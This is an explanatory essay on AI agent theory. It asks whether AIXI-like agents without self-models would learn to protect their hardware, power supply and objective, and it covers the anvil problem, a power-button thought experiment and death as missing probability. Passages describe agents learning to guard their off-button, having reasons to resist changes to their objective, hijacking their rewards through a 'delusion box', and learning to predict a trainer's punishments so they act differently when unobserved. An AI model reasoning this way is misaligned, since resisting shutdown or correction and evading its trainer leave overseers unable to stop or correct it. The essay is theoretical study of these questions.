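# Can an agent without a self-model learn to protect its hardware and its objective?

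## Agents that stand outside their world, and the anvil problem

In the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions based on what it has perceived, in order to maximize its objective, which may be a reward signal or whatever a utility function measures. The leading mathematical theories of agents make the simplifying assumption that the agent is outside the world it acts on, much as a player is outside a video game. The agent learns about the world through its inputs and acts on it through its outputs, but nothing that happens in the world can disturb the process that chooses its actions.

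A physical machine has no such protection, because it runs on a computer that needs electricity, stores its memories where someone can erase them, and executes code that someone can rewrite. The natural way to cope with this would be a self-model, the part of an agent's beliefs that represents the agent itself, including the hardware that computes its choices. Some well-known theoretical agents cannot have one. Can such an agent still learn to protect its computer and its objective, using only its actions and what it perceives after them? The debate has mostly been about AIXI, an agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in March 2000.

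### Building AIXI

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent, and nobody could run it. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) has the agent interact with its environment in cycles. In each cycle, the agent sends out an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule that determines its next action from the history of actions and percepts.

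Hutter models the agent and environment as two Turing machines (the standard idealisation of a computer) that share two tapes. The agent writes actions on one for the environment to read, and the environment writes percepts on the other for the agent to read. Each machine also has a private work tape for its calculations, which the other machine can't access. The whole dispute arises because, under this arrangement, the environment can send the agent terrible percepts but can't change how the agent computes.

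The agent's goal is to maximize the sum of its rewards up to some last cycle, called its horizon. If it knew its environment exactly, it could calculate the total reward for every sequence of actions and pick the best. If it knew only the probabilities of different outcomes, it could compare average totals instead. Hutter studied the case where the agent knows neither the environment nor the probabilities.

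Hutter begins with a prior, the weights that the agent gives to possible environments before it has seen anything, which he takes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. A computable environment is one that some program can simulate by reading the agent's actions and printing percepts. AIXI gives each such program a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so ten extra bits reduce it to about a thousandth. Simpler environments therefore get more weight, but every computable environment gets some.

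The agent then learns by eliminating programs that don't fit its history. Suppose it has a lever and is considering only two programs: a 20-bit program in which every pull gives one unit of reward, and a 23-bit program in which only the first three pulls do. After three rewarded pulls, both programs still fit the history, and the shorter one has eight times the weight of the longer one. A fourth pull that gives no reward permanently rules out the shorter program.

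To choose an action, AIXI looks ahead. For each action open to it now, it considers every percept that might follow, then every action it could take next, and so on to the horizon. It works back from the end, averaging over percepts with the weights of the surviving programs, and wherever one of its own future actions comes up it takes the best one. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write the whole rule in one line:

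$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $k$ is the present cycle and $m$ the horizon; $a$, $o$ and $r$ stand for an action, an observation and a reward, and the subscript gives the cycle. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program, and $q$ is a program for it. The last sum is over the programs that print exactly these percepts when they read exactly these actions, each weighted by $2^{-\ell(q)}$. The actions and percepts before cycle $k$ come from the agent's history, so programs that contradict that history are excluded. The square bracket adds up the rewards still to come. Each $\sum$ over percepts averages over what the world might do, and each $\max$ over actions represents the assumption that the agent will take the best action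 available at that point. The $\arg\max$ returns the best action rather than its value.

AIXI's appeal is its generality. Hutter shows that its predictions converge rapidly on those of the true environment, as long as that environment is computable. But the guarantee covers only the course of events that the agent's own actions bring about, not the results of actions it has never tried. It also doesn't apply to a world that contains AIXI, because such a world is not computable.

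### Why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

An agent's hypothesis class is the set of environments to which it gives some probability. AIXI's class is enormous but does not include AIXI itself. To apply AIXI's formula, a machine would have to know which of infinitely many programs print a given string of percepts, and no algorithm can settle in general whether a program will ever finish printing. A machine could at best get closer to the right answer over time, without knowing when it had reached it. The environments in AIXI's class are all ordinary programs. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI as sitting at a harder level of incomputability than the environments it considers. Demski and Garrabrant describe the agent as made of a different and more powerful sort of stuff than its world.

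This may only be an artefact of infinite computing power, and a version that fits on a real computer might appear on its own list. Hutter constructed a computable version, AIXI*tl*, so this possibility is easy to check.

AIXI*tl* limits program length to $l$ bits and computation time to $t$ steps per program in each cycle. Before it starts, it searches every possible proof up to a fixed length and keeps the programs proven never to estimate their future reward above the true expectation under AIXI's prior. In every cycle, it runs each remaining program of at most $l$ bits for at most $t$ steps. Each program returns an action and a reward estimate, and AIXI*tl* carries out the action with the highest estimate. This takes roughly $t \cdot 2^l$ steps per cycle. For programs of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, the factor $2^l$ exceeds $10^{30}$.

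That running time keeps AIXI*tl* off its own list of candidate programs. A candidate has $t$ steps per cycle and the whole agent takes up to $2^l$ times as many, so no candidate can simulate even one cycle of the agent it belongs to. Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, makes the same point but mistakenly treats $t \cdot 2^l$ as the agent's size. By Hutter's theorem, the code of AIXI*tl* is tiny and its length grows only with the logarithm of the budgets, so it could meet the length limit for candidates. A program can also contain its own complete text, as quines do.

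Despite this exclusion, AIXI may still be able to have a useful model of itself. A commenter on *would aixi protect itself*, a forum post about the same agent, argued that no agent has a complete model of itself, that humans get by on crude ones, and that AIXI could likewise hold a simplified but useful one. This seems right as far as it goes. A computable approximation of AIXI is an ordinary program, so AIXI's hypothesis class includes worlds that contain such approximations. The class lacks an exact copy of AIXI, but people can avoid dangers such as cliffs without an exact copy of their own brains.

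### Three meanings of "no self-model"

People who write that AIXI has no self-model can mean at least three things, and AIXI's situation differs among them.

They may mean that none of the agent's hypotheses contains the agent. This is true of AIXI and AIXI*tl*, though a hypothesis could still contain a rough sketch of the agent.

They may mean that the agent plans its actions without predicting them. This is true of AIXI by definition, since its formula sums over percepts weighted by probability but takes a $\max$ over actions. AIXI assigns no probabilities to its own future actions and assumes it will take the best ones. Fox points out in *Anvil Problem*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, that the calculation therefore assumes the agent will keep choosing the best action up to the horizon, even in a future where something has predictably destroyed the machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive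 Intelligence* (2025) contrasts AIXI's kind of agent, which has a prior over environments alone, with a kind that has a prior over agent and environment together and so can predict its own actions. An agent of the second kind might still know nothing about its hardware.

Or they may mean that the agent has no belief linking its percepts to a physical machine. AIXI starts out this way but need not stay so. In Bensinger's dialogue *The Problem with AIXI*, an imaginary defender of AIXI named Xia proposes mounting a scanner over the agent's transistors. The scanner prints a 0 or a 1 to the input tape according to the state of the transistor beneath it. From this feed and a camera pointed at its own casing, the agent could learn in detail how events in a particular box correlate with changes in what it sees. Bensinger grants that AIXI could learn to predict the scanner's readings correctly, but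 he objects that it will still treat its next choice as the outcome of a correct update on intact memories, whatever the scanner has just shown about the chips that hold them.

So AIXI can find the box and learn how it affects AIXI's percepts, but it has no hypothesis in which the box chooses AIXI's actions. Much of the disagreement over AIXI seems to arise because one side focuses on what it can learn about the box and the other on the hypothesis it lacks.

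### The anvil

The anvil problem got its name from a blog comment that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky posted on 15 March 2008 under the essay "Qualitatively Confused" on Overcoming Bias. He wrote that both AIXI and AIXI*tl* would sooner or later "drop an anvil on their own heads" out of curiosity about the result, because neither agent can conceive of an outside event changing the structure of its own computation. In 2012 Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox used the name "Anvil problem" in a book chapter, where they wrote that AIXI would not care if an anvil was about to fall on it.

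Suppose a robot runs a good approximation of AIXI and has learned a fair amount of physics. The program that best fits its history will plausibly consist of the laws of physics plus two patches. One patch feeds the agent's actions into the simulated world where the wires to the motors begin, and the other reads off percepts where the wires from the camera end. The simulated world also contains the processor, but only as a slab of silicon, because the program treats the actions as coming from outside. If an anvil crushes the simulated processor but spares the wires, the first patch keeps feeding in actions. The agent therefore values the future after the crash as if it would still be there to choose actions, and the only loss it counts is the broken silicon. If another program that fits the history predicts a reward after the crash, the agent will see little to lose by testing that prediction.

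Bensinger offers several guesses about what the agent would expect to perceive after destroying its own hardware. An agent that has spent its whole life in a laboratory will probably expect to keep seeing the laboratory. One that has noticed grit on its camera lens might expect smashing the camera to improve the view. Another might conclude that it could lift heavier things without its clumsy body in the way.

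The argument shows that AIXI cannot express one true description of the danger, roughly "my choosing will stop". This does not mean that AIXI will drop the anvil, because other descriptions could produce the same caution. "After the box breaks, the reward is zero for ever" is an ordinary environment program, and some versions of the theory even let the stream of percepts end, as a formal stand-in for death. An agent that gave such hypotheses enough weight would avoid anvils without understanding why they are fatal. Whether it would come to do so in time depends on what it has had the chance to learn.

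Hutter has never accepted that AIXI would destroy itself. He replies that for most of history people were dualists, who believed in an immaterial mind or soul separate from the physical world, and they mostly got along fine.

Bensinger's essay, written years before Hutter's reply appeared in print, already offers a sort of answer to it. People who believe in an afterlife still have death among their hypotheses, and AIXI does not. People also feel pain, which teaches them to protect their bodies long before they have any theory about their minds, and those born without it injure themselves badly. Even pain and a normal human brain are not enough at first. One reader of the essay remarked that his children would have been maimed or killed long ago by exactly this sort of mistake if their parents had not kept watch.

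Hutter had said much the same about robots in 2003. A robot that malfunctions earns less reward, so a robot that maximises reward will try to maintain itself. But some failures give no warning. A robot may work perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stop for good, with no time to learn from the experience. Hutter concluded that such a robot cannot start from scratch and needs either some built-in abilities, like the reflexes and innate behaviour of animals, or a guarded childhood like a human's.

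Together, these remarks support the claim that an agent with a false theory of its own mind can still behave sensibly if something else makes it cautious early on. This is narrower than the claim that dualism is harmless. AIXI, as defined, has no reflexes, pain or parents to make it cautious, though its builders could provide substitutes for all three.

### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant, two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the best-known illustration of the wider problem. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only on the screen and affects only with the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game that this one might turn out to be. He never has to think about himself, and can treat himself as an unchanging, indivisible atom, because nothing in the game can alter his brain. Agents of this type are dualistic,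 and Demski and Garrabrant offer AIXI as a good theoretical model of them. Hutter and Wyeth's 2025 paper also uses the video-game comparison, and describes AIXI as a dualist because it assumes that its policy is fixed and that nothing in the environment can overwrite it.

Emmy is an embedded agent, which means she lives inside the world she is trying to improve. Demski and Garrabrant list four ways her position differs from Alexei's. She has no clearly defined input and output channels. She is smaller than her environment, so she cannot store even one fully accurate model of it. She can think about herself and improve herself, so she can also spoil her own goals by accident. She is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her, so whatever breaks other things can break her. It is also unclear what it means for Emmy to "choose" an action, because which action she takes is itself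 a fact about the world she is studying.

No complete theory of embedded agents like Emmy exists. Demski and Garrabrant wrote their survey to map what is missing, and they use AIXI partly as a foil and partly as an example of the clarity they would like to have about her. The anvil problem concerns an agent that combines features of Alexei and Emmy. A real machine built on AIXI's principles would reason like Alexei, as if from outside the world, but its processor would be part of the world, as Emmy is. Events in the world could therefore affect the processor whether or not the machine had a hypothesis that it was embedded.

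### Four things to protect

The question of whether such an agent would protect itself is too broad, because "itself" covers several things, and damage to each affects the agent's perceptions differently.

The simplest case is the agent's power supply and body. A low battery or a jammed arm usually causes lost time, failed movements or lower reward. If the agent survives the failure and learns from percepts, it can connect those losses with what came before them.

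Memory is a harder case because the agent learns by comparing its hypotheses with its history, and erasing or rewriting part of that history may also remove the evidence of the tampering.

Interference can also affect the decision procedure, the code and circuitry that turn a history into an action. The machine then does something its policy would not have chosen. The agent may later find that action in its record, and how it interprets the action depends on whether it trusts the record or recomputes what it would have done.

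Altering a robot's battery, memory or code may leave it worse off by its own standards. The objective is the strangest of the four, because altering it changes those standards. Afterward, the agent will judge everything by the new objective and may find nothing wrong, so any reason to resist has to come beforehand, from an agent that still has the old objective and can foresee the effects of the change.

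## Learning from power cuts and damage that can be repaired

An agent that comes back after a power cut can learn from it if the cut leaves some trace in what the agent perceives afterwards. In December 2011 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong posted a thought experiment, developed with Daniel Dewey and Owain Evans, in which the agent learns to guard its power supply even though the trace is very small.

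### A button that skips a step

Armstrong's agent is a version of AIXI whose utility is the number of Grues (imaginary objects) in its universe, added up over time with a cutoff or a discount on the distant future. At each step the agent outputs some bits. A Grue appears if the first bit is 1 and disappears if it is 0. The agent observes the current number of Grues and the current time, which in our universe it could work out from the positions of the stars. It has been running long enough to have learned how all of this works.

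There is also a power button. When someone presses it, the agent turns off for one step and then comes back on. The agent can see the press, but it can't perceive being off. The clock reads $n$ at one observation and $n+2$ at the next, so to the agent, the universe seems to have jumped forward.

A jump in the clock isn't bad in itself, but Armstrong points out that things tend to decay or go missing when nobody is looking after them. Suppose the agent has 100 Grues and adds one per step while it is on, and thieves take five during any step when it is off. Without a press, it will have 101 Grues after the next step, then 102, then 103. With a press, it will have 95, then 96, then 97. It stays six Grues short because the thieves took five, it missed a turn to make one, and it was already making Grues as fast as it could. Over ten steps, counting the missed one, the press reduces its total utility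 by 60 units.

That figure depends on the thieves and on which steps count towards the agent's utility. The table gives the utility the agent loses over ten counted steps by pressing once.

| Steps that count | Thieves take five | No theft |
|---|---|---|
| Every tick of the outside clock | 60 | 10 |
| Only steps the agent observes | 50 | 0 |

In the bottom right cell, the agent sees 101 Grues, then 102, then 103, as it would have without the press. Everything happens one tick later, but the delay doesn't affect its objective, so it has no reason to protect the button. This holds only if its cutoff is also measured in observed steps. If the agent counts only the Grues it observes but must stop at a fixed time on the outside clock, a press makes it lose one observation, worth 110 units here even without thieves.

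So the agent has no general dislike of being off. If unattended Grues multiplied, the same reasoning could lead it to press the button itself.

### How the agent would work out what the button does

The agent also has to discover that the button is responsible, which it can do with AIXI's usual weighting of programs by length. Suppose the clock has jumped three times in the first thousand steps. One program might list when the three jumps happened, using about ten bits for each. Another might contain a rule that the clock jumps whenever someone presses the button. Say this rule takes 40 bits, because the program has to pick out the button from everything else in view. After three jumps, the list is shorter, at 30 bits. After six, the list takes 60 bits and the rule still takes 40, so the rule has about a million times the weight. These figures are made up, but only the list gets longer with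 each press.

An agent can learn that presses are bad for it without learning how to prevent them. Hutter's guarantee covers only what follows from actions the agent takes, so an agent that has never put a lid on anything may be wrong about what lids do. This seems a small obstacle for an agent that has spent a long time moving objects around, since it can learn about lids from boxes that have nothing to do with its power supply.

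Armstrong suggests that the agent could then generalise from the button to other things that make it stop or stutter, such as power surges and knocks, which have the same effect on the clock. A program could contain a separate rule for each, but a single rule may be shorter: the next observation arrives only when a certain component in a certain box has power. This rule also covers frayed cables and flat batteries, which the agent may never have come across. If the agent believes this rule, it will look after the cable, the battery and the box.

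This program is a theory of physics in which one box has a strange influence on the passage of time. It doesn't include the claim "that box is me". The agent also doesn't have to search the whole universe for a box to treat as special. As one reader commented on *The Problem with AIXI*, any program that AIXI gives weight to must already single out one part of the universe, because that is where the agent's actions go in and its percepts come out.

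The theory is wrong about what is happening, and the same error would appear if someone doubled the speed of the processor. The agent would conclude that the rest of the world had slowed to half speed. It would probably welcome this, since it could make twice as many Grues between sunrises. Bensinger argues that AIXI*tl*, the computable version of AIXI, can't understand that improving itself would change its future actions. A faster processor is a partial exception, because the agent can value the extra time without knowing that its own thinking has sped up.

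### The laptop

A similar argument came up in the comments under an earlier essay in Bensinger's series, *Building Phenomenological Bridges*. The essay is about bridge hypotheses, the beliefs that connect an agent's experiences to physical things. Some connect an experience to its cause in the environment, and others to the hardware that runs the agent. An AI might look at its own transistors under a microscope and find that each has a positive or negative voltage, but it would still need a hypothesis about which voltage corresponds to a 1 in its data. Bensinger wants agents to assign probabilities to such hypotheses and revise them, because neither the agent nor its designers can be certain how its experiences relate to its circuits.

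A commenter replied that AIXI could learn to protect its hardware by tinkering with it. Suppose AIXI, or something close to it, runs on a laptop that it can see and manipulate. It flips a bit in the laptop's memory and sees blue. It flips other bits and other parts of its experience change. Eventually it infers that the laptop controls what it perceives, and that dropping an anvil on the laptop would be a mistake. The commenter compared this with how scientists found out that people think with their brains, and added that if convincing new research showed that intelligence was located in the leg, people would become much more protective of their legs without any introspection.

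Bensinger answered that AIXI cannot represent "X is myself". It can represent only programs that output strings of digits, and destruction is not equivalent to any string of digits. He made the same point in the discussion of *The Problem with AIXI*, where he said that AIXI can consider every physical hypothesis about how the world could be, but not every indexical hypothesis (one about where in the world the agent itself is).

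This is a reasonable reply to someone who claims that AIXI would come to understand what the laptop is. It is a much weaker reply to the claim that AIXI would look after the laptop, at least where the damage is temporary. A power cut shows up as a string of digits, because the clock reads $n$ and then $n+2$. So does a flipped bit that turns the picture blue. An agent that can predict these strings and prefers some of them to others has what it needs to take care of the laptop.

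Another reader of *The Problem with AIXI* challenged Bensinger on this. Suppose AIXI notices a large computer, called BRAIN, whose outputs match its own almost exactly. It might guess that its outputs affect the world only through BRAIN. To test this, it could make a trivial change to BRAIN so that the two outputs differ when nothing important is happening, and see which one affects the world. It wouldn't use an anvil for the test, since that would be very harmful if the guess were right.

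Bensinger thought this was a reasonable scenario but replied that AIXI would always treat BRAIN as just a tool, like a shovel or a remote-controlled robot. AIXI would not expect any change to BRAIN to destroy AIXI's own input, output or working memory, and people are more careful with an object they think is themselves than with one they think is a useful toy. The reader answered that AIXI would still expect losing BRAIN to stop its outputs from affecting its inputs, which seems like reason enough to be careful.

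I side with neither entirely.

The reader seems right about temporary damage, where a valuable tool and a body need much the same care. Bensinger's distinction matters more for changes unlike anything the agent has experienced, because an agent that doesn't count itself among the thinking machines it observes can't learn from what happens to them the way a person learns from other people's injuries.

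In the same discussion, Wyeth summarised another of Hutter's reasons for doubting the anvil problem, which is that an agent forms a model of itself by watching its own actions through its camera, much as a person can see their own hand while writing. Wyeth added that the model might leave out the part of the hardware that produces and stores the agent's action bits.

Trainers could speed this up with small, reversible faults. Xia, the defender of AIXI in Bensinger's dialogue, suggests sticking a magnet to one of the robot's fuses so that the agent sees its right arm slow down. After many such faults, it would know which changes to its hardware go with which changes in its performance. Unlike a trainer's punishment, a slow arm still lowers performance when the trainer leaves the room. But the agent would learn only about faults that someone has thought to try, or that resemble them.

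### Parts that seem to do nothing

Commenters in an older thread debated whether AIXI would protect its body. One argued that it would not, because AIXI would expect the patch that feeds its actions into the simulated world to keep working whatever happened to the processor.

The other commenter thought that AIXI would eventually abandon the patch. Once it had seen enough of its own workings, or of similar machines, the simplest program would be one in which the processor produces the actions by ordinary physics, and a patch that overrides physics would only add complexity. The first commenter replied that AIXI couldn't use such a program to choose between actions, because a program that works out the agent's actions by itself and ignores the ones it receives predicts the same reward whatever the agent does.

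That reply is correct, given how AIXI chooses, but there are intermediate programs. A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* described programs that accept the agent's next action and then hand control to a simulated agent inside the program. The next action matters in these programs because it could damage the simulated agent and reduce later rewards. Such a program has to specify when the handover happens, which requires about ten bits to pick one moment among the first thousand. If it is otherwise identical to the patched program, it gets roughly a thousandth of that program's weight.

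AIXI doesn't need these exotic programs to learn from power cuts. A program whose patch keeps working while the processor is off predicts that the clock will read $n+1$ at the next observation. The clock instead reads $n+2$, so AIXI discards the program. The remaining programs include some in which the patch works only while the box has power. The patch still isn't real, but in these programs it fails when the real processor does.

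A harder objection came up in the discussion of the laptop. Suppose AIXI studies its circuits closely. It finds some components that carry signals to the motors, and these clearly matter. It also finds components in the processor that actually compute its choices. In AIXI's model the choices come from the patch, so these components seem to do nothing except draw power, produce heat and risk a short circuit that could damage the important parts. An engineer who found such components on a circuit diagram would remove them. The commenter who made this argument expected AIXI to cut them out very carefully, not to smash the whole laptop out of curiosity.

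Another commenter replied that every computable agent has to treat some part of itself as a black box, and that a sensible one would leave alone whatever it didn't understand. The first commenter answered that this works until the agent looks inside the box and thinks it understands what it sees.

Temporary damage partly solves this problem. If the agent cuts power for one step to the component it believes is a parasite, the clock jumps and some Grues go missing, which refutes the theory that the component does nothing. An agent that tests components one at a time, and can recover from each test, could therefore learn to protect many parts whose purpose it misunderstands. Someone or something else must restore the power, since the agent can't do so while it is off. The fault must also stop the agent rather than change its choices, which would leave a different kind of evidence.

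### Rewards instead of Grues

An early commenter on Armstrong's post objected that AIXI maximizes its rewards, not the number of Grues. Its builders could base the rewards on that number, but AIXI would take control of the rewards if it could. Skipped time matters to it only if the skip changes the sequence of numbers it receives.

The objection holds for AIXI as Hutter defined it, but Armstrong's agent is better understood as a close relative with a different objective. Readers of *The Problem with AIXI* discussed agents of this kind, including one by Alex Mennen whose utility depends on the environment itself. One reader thought that an agent with preferences about a model of the world could locate itself in that model. Another pointed out how hard it would be to build an agent that cares about the world when it has only its perceptions to work from.

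Much of the argument about the power button still works with rewards. Suppose a device counts the Grues in each cycle and sends that number as the reward. While AIXI is off there is no cycle, so its formula has no term for the missed step, and the second row of the table applies. If there are thieves, a press loses AIXI 50 units of reward over the next ten cycles, which gives it a reason to guard the button. Without thieves, AIXI loses nothing, not even the 10 units that Armstrong's agent could lose merely by being late.

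Whether AIXI has a reason to protect its Grues and its power supply depends on how the rewards are calculated. Suppose the device instead gives one unit of reward for each new Grue and ignores the total. AIXI will then receive ten units over its next ten active cycles, whether or not someone presses the button or thieves come in the meantime, so it has no reason to protect its Grues or its power supply.

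Whether an agent prefers to be on or off does not depend simply on whether its rewards are positive or negative. A commenter in the laptop discussion illustrated this by imagining a reward of −0.999 and a "lack of reward" of −1. These numbers make the agent sound like a tortured creature that longs for death, but the mathematics is the same. For a single press, both futures contain the same number of cycles, so subtracting a constant from every reward lowers both totals equally and leaves the choice unchanged. The sign would matter if the designers changed the formula to count each missed step as a zero, because an agent whose rewards were all negative would then do best by holding the button down.

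The warning about AIXI taking over the controls applies to some agents with other goals too. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied four agents modelled on AIXI, which respectively sought reward, a goal, accurate predictions and knowledge. They gave each one a "delusion box", which lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. All but the knowledge-seeking agent would use the box constantly. A Grue-loving agent that judges its success by the count it observes could likewise settle for a false count.

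Thieves can't steal Grues that exist only in a false reading, so the agent loses nothing in a short power cut if the reading is still at its maximum when the power returns. It would still have reason to guard the button if someone might use the interruption to take the delusion box away.

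## Damage the agent cannot survive

An agent can learn from a temporary power cut because, when the power returns, it observes that the clock has jumped. If the power never returns, the agent has no next observation to compare with its prediction, so it cannot learn by trial and error from damage it does not survive.

Theorists often avoid this difficulty by assuming that the environment is ergodic, which means that the agent can get from any situation to any other if it acts suitably. Every mistake is then reversible. But the real world contains traps, which *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents related to AIXI, describes as states with very low reward and no way out.

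Traps endanger every learner, with or without a self-model. Suppose an agent faces a red door and a blue door. In one world, the red door leads to a fatal drop and the blue door to a reward, and in another the two are swapped. If the agent has seen nothing that distinguishes the two worlds, whichever door it opens first will kill it in one of them. A complete map of its own circuits wouldn't help, since the circuits are the same in both worlds. It needs information about the doors before it acts, which could come from an inborn fear, a warning or experience of something similar.

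One reader of Bensinger's series concluded that the anvil problem is just this general problem and has nothing to do with whether an agent can represent itself. In the discussion of *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger distinguished ignorance from bias. A newborn might drop an anvil on its head out of ignorance, because it has never seen anything dangerous happen to anyone, and it would learn better with experience. AIXI might do so because its prior leaves out the truth, a bias that experience can't correct. But he accepted that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI started without a conception of death and eventually formed one. His criticism therefore depends largely on whether AIXI can come to expect death, or something that affects its choices in the same way, while it is still alive.

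### Death as missing probability

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AIXI's mathematics already contains an estimate of the agent's chance of dying. AIXI's probabilities for all the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1, and the paper treats the shortfall as the probability of death. The shortfall arises because some programs in AIXI's hypothesis class get stuck and never print another percept, and no algorithm can weed all of them out. AIXI's probabilities therefore form a semimeasure, a function that gives every history a probability at least as large as the sum of the probabilities of all the ways it could continue.

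The shortfall at any step is

$$L_\nu(h, a) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h, a)$$

where $\nu$ is the semimeasure, $h$ is the history so far, $a$ is the action the agent has just taken and $e$ runs over the possible next percepts. If the agent thinks that only three percepts could follow, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.07, the shortfall is 0.03. Martin and his coauthors read this as a 3% chance of death. The agent's policy needs a new percept before it can choose the next action, so if no percept arrives, the agent can't act again.

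They prove that this kind of death is equivalent to a more familiar kind, in which the agent receives a special percept with zero reward forever. If the missing probability is assigned to that percept, every policy keeps exactly the same value, because the agent adds up rewards weighted by their probabilities, and a percept that never comes adds nothing to the total, just like a reward of zero. An anonymous AIXI specialist whom Bensinger consulted had already made a similar point informally, saying that there is no real distinction between the end of all observations and an endless observation of "black" with a fixed reward.

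It follows that AIXI can take death into account without representing it, since it values every future in which the percepts stop at zero.

Death has a value of zero, which is good or bad depending on the alternatives. Martin and colleagues consider an agent called AIμ, which knows the true environment from the start. If rewards are never negative and some other action has a value above zero, AIμ will never take an action that is certain to kill it at once. If all rewards are negative, it will take such an action whenever it can. Death is therefore the worst possible outcome when rewards range from 0 to 1, and the best when they range from −1 to 0.

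### Subtracting 1 from every reward

These theorems are about certain death, but the same thing happens with a moderate risk. Suppose an agent discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 per step and receives a reward only if it survives the step. A risky action pays 0.5 and leaves the agent alive with probability 0.9. A safe action pays 0.4 and never kills it. If the agent always takes the same action, the values satisfy

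$$V_{\text{risky}} = 0.9\,(0.5 + 0.9\,V_{\text{risky}}), \qquad V_{\text{safe}} = 0.4 + 0.9\,V_{\text{safe}}$$

which gives about 2.37 for the risky action and 4 for the safe one. The extra 0.1 per step isn't worth the danger.

Now subtract 1 from every reward, so that the risky action pays −0.5 and the safe one −0.6.

| Change to every reward | Always risky | Always safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.37 | 4 |
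| Subtract 0.31 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Subtract 1 | −2.37 | −6 |

The agent now prefers the risky action, mainly because it ends the losses sooner. Subtracting a constant from every reward lowers a policy's value more the longer the agent expects to live under it. After discounting, the safe policy collects the equivalent of 10 rewards and the risky policy about 4.74, so subtracting 1 from each reward lowers their values by 10 and about 4.74. With the single press of the power button, the subtraction couldn't change the agent's preference because both futures had the same number of cycles.

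The middle row shows that the agent can become reckless while all its rewards are still positive. If the designers subtract 0.31, the actions yield rewards of 0.19 and 0.09, and the agent is indifferent between them. If they subtract slightly more, it will choose the action that risks its destruction, even though it would still refuse certain destruction.

Martin and his coauthors suggest that designers could use this as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would want to destroy itself, and would do so once it was able to, before it became dangerously intelligent. They admit that a suicidal agent is also a hazard, and that it would need a relatively safe way to destroy itself.

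Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question whether the missing probability represents death. A program that stops printing may just have failed as a predictor, in which case the missing probability measures the agent's ignorance about what comes next. They know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of dying. In their alternative interpretation, the agent has a set of probability distributions, one for each possible way of distributing the missing probability.

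In the example, a cautious agent could deal with its ignorance by assuming the worst, so that the missing tenth of the probability always leads to the lowest possible reward at every later step. With rewards from 0 to 1, the lowest is zero, so the risky action is still worth 2.37 and the safe one 4. With rewards from −1 to 0, the lowest is −1 at every step, or −10 in total. The risky action is then worth about −7.63 and the safe one −6, so the agent still chooses the safe action. The suicidal behaviour therefore comes from treating silence as a reward of zero, and designers could choose another rule.

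### Growing confidence

Unlike AIμ, AIXI has to estimate its risk of death from experience, and that experience is biased because it includes only histories in which AIXI has survived. Martin and colleagues compare AIXI's belief in the true, risky environment with its belief in a safe version, where death is impossible and the percepts keep the same relative probabilities. They prove that the ratio between the two beliefs never shifts in favour of the risky environment.

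Suppose an agent starts with equal belief in two environments that are identical except that one carries a 10% risk of death at every step. The risky environment gives each percept 0.9 times the probability that the safe one does, so after surviving 50 steps the agent favours the safe one by nearly 200 to 1. Only the agent's death would be evidence for the risky one, and the agent can't learn from that. In the long run, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step goes to zero, whatever the true risk.

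This holds only along the path that the agent actually takes. Martin et al. point out that AIXI learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that no action could kill it. Suppose one action is always safe and another means jumping off a cliff. An agent that has never jumped has gained no evidence for the safe twin, because the other action is harmless in both environments, so it can go on believing that the jump would kill it.

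An agent that starts out cautious about cliffs may stay cautious, while one that takes the same gamble every day and keeps surviving will grow more confident. People can make this mistake too, but they also see what happens to others who take the gamble. One reader of *The Problem with AIXI* suggested giving AIXI*tl* the same advantage by putting several copies in a room with cameras and mirrors and letting each one read the others' observations and rewards. The reader thought that the simplest explanation would eventually be one that computes all the machines in the same way. If someone then dropped an anvil on one copy, the others would read garbage from it and might conclude that anvils are bad for machines like themselves.

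Another reader objected that destroying one copy doesn't end another's input, and that no copy can hold a full model of its twin. Neither objection seems decisive, because a surviving copy doesn't need a full model of its twin to learn that a crushed box sends garbage or nothing down its wire. The copy's prediction for its own wire depends on whether its best program has one rule for all the wires or makes an exception for that one. A single rule will often be shorter, though the copy has no direct evidence against the exception.

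### Teaching by punishment

Pain could also teach an agent about fatal dangers, since it comes before the damage is complete. In Bensinger's dialogue, Xia proposes that a trainer lower AIXI's rewards a little as it starts to lift an anvil above its head, and raise them as it moves away from the rim of a volcano. Xia would combine this with the barely safe tampering that teaches the agent how its hardware works. AIXI generalises very well, so after eight deadly things that hurt more the closer it gets, it should recognise that a ninth is dangerous.

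Bensinger replies that this might work for a robot that never needs to go near a cliff. But a robot that rescues mountain climbers has to work at the edge, where a safe movement and a fatal one may differ only slightly.

He also points out that the agent learns to predict the trainer. The punishments track what the trainer thinks is dangerous, so if the trainer is unlikely to notice an exotic threat, AIXI may correctly predict that no punishment will follow. It might also notice that the trainer's hands move towards the button before each punishment. A good reasoner would test what happens when the hands aren't there by going to the edge alone, and would find that it isn't punished.

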